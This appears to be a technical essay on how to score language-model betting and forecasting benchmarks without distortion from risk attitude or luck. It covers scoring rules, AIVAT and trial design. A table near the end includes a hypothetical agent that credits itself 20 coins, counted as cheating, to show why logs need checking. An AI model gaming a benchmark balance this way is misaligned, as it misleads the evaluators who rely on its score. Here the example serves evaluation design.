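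A risk-averse model might still report probabilities closer to 50% than it believes. Cutting the stakes on each question to a hundredth would raise the report in the earlier example from 67% to 79.8%, almost the agent's true belief of 80%, but smaller stakes don't reduce this distortion for every risk attitude.

The main cost is that probabilities don't show whether a model can choose a sensible stake.

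### Resetting the balance

An evaluator who wants to keep wagers in the test can give the model a fresh 100 coins for every question. A loss on one question then doesn't reduce what the model can bet on the next, so it gains nothing by saving coins for later questions. Provost and colleagues do this in poker by resetting the stacks after every hand.

Stake size still affects the score. Suppose two models each make ten bets at even odds and predict correctly 60% of the time. One stakes 10 coins on each bet and has an expected total profit of 20 coins, while the other stakes all 100 and has an expected total profit of 200. Dividing each model's profit by the coins it staked gives 20% for both. That percentage overstates the ability of a model that bets only on its few surest questions, so the evaluator should also report how many bets each model made.

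Hiding earlier results would help too, because a model may react to a loss even when the loss no longer matters. But it would also prevent the model from learning from those results. In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues found that runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never adapted. Some of that gap may be because the stronger models adapted more often.

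### Fixing the stake

If a model must bet 10 coins at even odds on every question, its balance depends only on how many answers it gets right. Getting 60 out of 100 right earns 200 coins. The fixed stake prevents the model's attitude to risk from affecting how much it bets, but the balance adds no information beyond accuracy. A fixed stake is more useful when the odds vary, because the balance then also reflects whether the model can find bets that pay more than their chance of winning justifies. If the model can skip bets, its caution affects the score again.

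In Prophet Arena, each bet is the same amount of money, which lets a few long shots decide the ranking. Buying one contract in each market can work better, because a 5-cent contract would then add only about a fifth as much variance as a 50-cent one. Long shots would rarely decide the ranking, although skill at spotting them would also count for less.

The evaluator can also place the bets. Each model reports probabilities, and the evaluator's software uses the same staking rule for every model, such as betting a quarter of the Kelly amount. Models with identical forecasts then finish with identical balances, and a garbled command can't stake 98% of a model's bankroll, as one did with Kimi's. The result still depends on luck and on the fraction the evaluator picks, since a larger fraction penalizes overconfident forecasts more.

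### Paying in chances of a prize

In theory, an evaluator can offer a reward without risk attitude affecting the result by letting the score set the chance of winning a single prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), the forecaster reports a probability and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if its squared error is below that number, so its chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error.

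Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that a hidden urn is red and a 20% chance that it is blue.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, so even a very cautious one should want the highest overall chance of winning, which it gets by reporting 80%. The working paper *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009) describes an experiment with 153 students in Japan, whose reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) confirmed the result using different people for each rule.

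However, explaining the incentives in detail can make the reports worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told people the chance that an urn was red and asked them to report it back. When people saw the chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of their reports were false. The rate was 21.7% when they were told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, and 32.5% when they got the full figures and a calculator for their overall chance of winning.

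When people had the full figures, their false reports tended towards 50%, but their risk attitudes did not predict these reports. Honest reporting is hard to sustain, probably because moving from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point but raises the chance of winning on blue from 36% to 51% (see table).

An evaluator could therefore tell a model that honesty gives it the best chance of winning and leave out the figures. Models that can do the arithmetic may not need this simplification, so both versions are worth testing. Either version works only if the model treats winning as its goal, since a model has no use for a prize.

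The evaluator should score the chance of winning, not the outcome of the draw. For the forecaster who reports 80%, scoring wins and losses instead would more than double the variance.

The same idea can apply to a balance. Suppose a model has 100 coins and one bet with a 60% chance of winning at even odds, and each coin it finishes with gives it a 0.5% chance of a prize. Staking 20 coins gives it a 52% chance of the prize, and staking everything gives it 60%. Cautious and bold models should both stake everything, which removes the difference between them but makes them go broke more often. People may not respond as the theory predicts. Hossain and Okui cite an earlier experiment in which paying in lottery chances failed to make people risk-neutral and worked worse than paying in cash.

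### Measuring risk attitude or setting it

An evaluator can measure how the reward distorts a model's answers and reverse the distortion, without changing the reward. Offerman and colleagues' method starts with events whose probabilities the experimenter knows. If a model reports 67% for events with an 80% chance, the evaluator treats a later report of 67% on a football match as 80%.

Measuring risk attitude separately takes extra calibration questions, and Hossain and Okui object that people's attitudes may differ between those questions and the real ones. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether this happens with language models. The researchers had six models rate the risk in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment tasks, then choose how boldly to act. Comparing the choices with the ratings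 distinguishes a model that misjudges the danger from one that accepts it.

Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. How strongly models reacted to rising risk also varied between tasks. A separate test might therefore identify which models are generally cautious, but a correction calculated from simple gambles could be badly wrong for a football season.

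Evaluators could also give every model the same risk attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent with a precise degree of caution. For example, the agent would exchange an even chance of $100 or nothing for a sure $38. It should stake about $20 on an even-odds bet it is 60% sure of winning and about $69 on one it is 80% sure of winning, if it has enough money. If a model followed the description exactly, an evaluator could calculate its confidence from its stake.

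Four open models readily adopted the attitude described in their prompts. Training the models to hold it worked well for two Gemma models but less well for two Qwen models. After training, one Gemma model was too cautious on every test question near the break-even point, and all four models had a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Prompting seems safer for an evaluation because it leaves the model unchanged.

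*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single trained model whose risk level a user can adjust without retraining. Running a benchmark at several levels would show whether the benchmark's ranking depends on caution. Steering a model's internal activations is another way to vary its risk level. Zhu and colleagues had little success with a direction based on words about risk and safety, but directions based on the model's own choices changed its gambling substantially.

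### Removing luck

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) developed *AIVAT*, a method for removing much of the luck from poker results. It compares the estimated value of each chance event with the average across all the events that could have happened. Suppose the estimated value of a pair of aces is 5 big blinds more than that of an average deal. If a model wins 8 big blinds with aces, the correction reduces its result to 3. These corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they don't favour any player, even if the estimated hand values are inaccurate.

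If the evaluator knows one player's strategy, AIVAT also averages over the other cards that player could have held while betting the same way, and corrects for that player's random choices. In no-limit hold'em, this reduced the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to 8. The number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the test needed about a tenth as many hands. At $0.30 a hand, this would reduce the cost of a 150,000-hand test from $45,000 to about $4,500.

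AIVAT suits a benchmark in which every model plays against the same known program. If all the players are language models whose betting probabilities the evaluator doesn't know, AIVAT can correct only for luck in the cards.

A careless or dishonest evaluator can also manipulate the result through the estimated hand values. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) used 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By choosing the hand values after seeing the results, they could make Pluribus look like either a clear winner or a clear loser. They could even make all the players appear to win about two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They advise fixing the hand values before collecting any data.

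AIVAT corrects poker scores for luck but not for caution. A model that folds too many good hands still gets a low score, as it should in a test of poker skill.

The method is harder to use in football betting because nobody knows the true chances. GPT-5.4's winning £8.64 bet on Arsenal v Aston Villa made a profit of about £78. If an evaluator valued the bet using the chances implied by the bookmakers' odds, it would count as an average loss of about 40p. But this assumes the bookmakers are right, so no model could appear to beat them. Simulated shops avoid this problem because the designer sets the chances, and the evaluator can give every model the same weather and suppliers.

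### Reporting more than the balance

Three very different agents can have the same average balance. Suppose each agent starts with 100 coins, forecasts ten events, and can bet on each event at even odds.

| Agent | Correct forecasts | Average balance | Standard deviation | Runs ending in ruin | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes 10 coins on every event | 60% | 120 | 31 | 0.01% | 0% |
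| Stakes all 100 on the first event, then stops | 60% | 120 | 98 | 40% | 0% |
| Credits itself 20 coins, then guesses at random with 10-coin bets | 50% | 120 | 32 | 0% | 100% |

Evaluators can tell these agents apart by the other columns, but not by the balance alone. KellyBench already reports forecast errors and experts' grades beside the balance. Counting rule violations takes the most work because someone has to read the logs, and some cheating will still go unnoticed.

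*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in an earlier review, *Measuring what Matters*, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most didn't assess whether luck could explain the differences. The review also found that only about half of the benchmarks justified why they were a valid measure of something important.

Repeated runs matter even without betting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Scores from single runs of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at the setting that should remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

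One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A betting benchmark could similarly report how often at least one of five runs makes a profit and how often all five do. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes separating variation between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. This would also help when some bets are much harder than others.

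With enough models, an evaluator can also check whether final balances rise with the accuracy of the models' probability estimates but not with their willingness to gamble, as measured in a separate test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this kind of check to 56 benchmarks.

### A trial to separate stakes from instructions

LLMCoin can't show whether stakes improve forecasts because the persona, the instructions and the stakes all changed together. A better trial would use the same "forecaster" persona in every run and vary only the stakes and the goal. In half of the runs, the model's goal would be to forecast as accurately as possible, and in the other half, to earn as many coins as possible. Half of the runs in each group would use stakes.

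In every run, the model would answer yes or no and give a rating from 1 to 100. In runs without stakes, the rating would only express confidence, and each correct forecast would earn one coin. In runs with stakes, the rating would also set the bet, with a rating of 100 staking 1/150 of the bankroll. The 150 bets in a round could then never add up to more than the bankroll, so the model would not have to keep track of the total. Because both kinds of run use the same format, comparing them would also show whether stakes carry more information about confidence than ordinary ratings.

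The results would point to different explanations. These figures are hypothetical:

| Explanation | No stakes, accuracy goal | No stakes, money goal | Stakes, accuracy goal | Stakes, money goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes improve accuracy | 79.1% | 79.1% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| The money goal improves accuracy | 79.1% | 81.5% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| Only the combination does | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 81.5% |

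The evaluator should replace most of the very strong and very weak answering models with ones that get about half of the questions right. Otherwise, forecasters could again do well just by learning which models are strong. The evaluator should also report how many runs fail in each condition, since dropping a model that stalls when it has to bet would hide a drawback of using stakes.

Todasco found a difference of 2.4 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 2.2 points with coins and 3.2 without, or about 2.7 combined. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs per condition is roughly

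2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.7² / 2.4² ≈ 20.

Because the standard deviation has to be estimated, a small correction raises this to 21. With the original nine runs per condition, the chance of detecting such a difference was below 50%.

With four conditions, the trial needs 84 runs, for example seven by each of three forecasters in each condition. If stakes have the same effect under both goals, the evaluator can compare all 42 runs with stakes against all 42 without, which is enough to detect a difference of about 1.7 points. Testing whether stakes have an effect only in combination with the money goal takes more data: about 40 runs per condition, or 160 in total, to detect a 2.4-point effect.

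Small pilots that find an effect often overestimate it. If the true difference is only 1.2 points, comparing two individual conditions would take about 80 runs per condition. The result would apply only to the forecasters and questions in the trial, however many runs the evaluator added.

### When to keep the stakes

Removing every source of distortion might leave a test with no money in it, which would be a poor test for an agent that will manage money. Grady and colleagues argue that existing forecasting benchmarks consist of varied, one-off questions, while a football season tests whether a model can repeatedly turn forecasts into bets without staking too much. A test of probabilities alone would not have shown that models in some KellyBench runs wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it.

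*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two threats to construct validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick identified. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of what it should measure, as when a test of money management has no stakes. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something the test isn't meant to measure, as when a test of pure forecasting is scored by final balance.

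Risk attitude is part of the ability being measured when the job includes deciding how much to risk and the owner has said how much risk is acceptable. If an owner gives an agent £1,000 and tells it never to let the balance fall below £800, staking £300 on one match is a mistake, however good the forecast. KellyBench's instruction to maximise long-term growth also makes some stakes wrong, such as betting the whole bankroll on an uncertain result. An instruction to finish with as much money as possible doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

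A test of money management could give the same agent a different goal in each run, such as growing £1,000 over a season, keeping at least £800, or reaching £2,000 by a deadline. A good manager should stake differently for each goal. An agent that always bets the same way may still finish with a high balance when the goal suits that way of betting.
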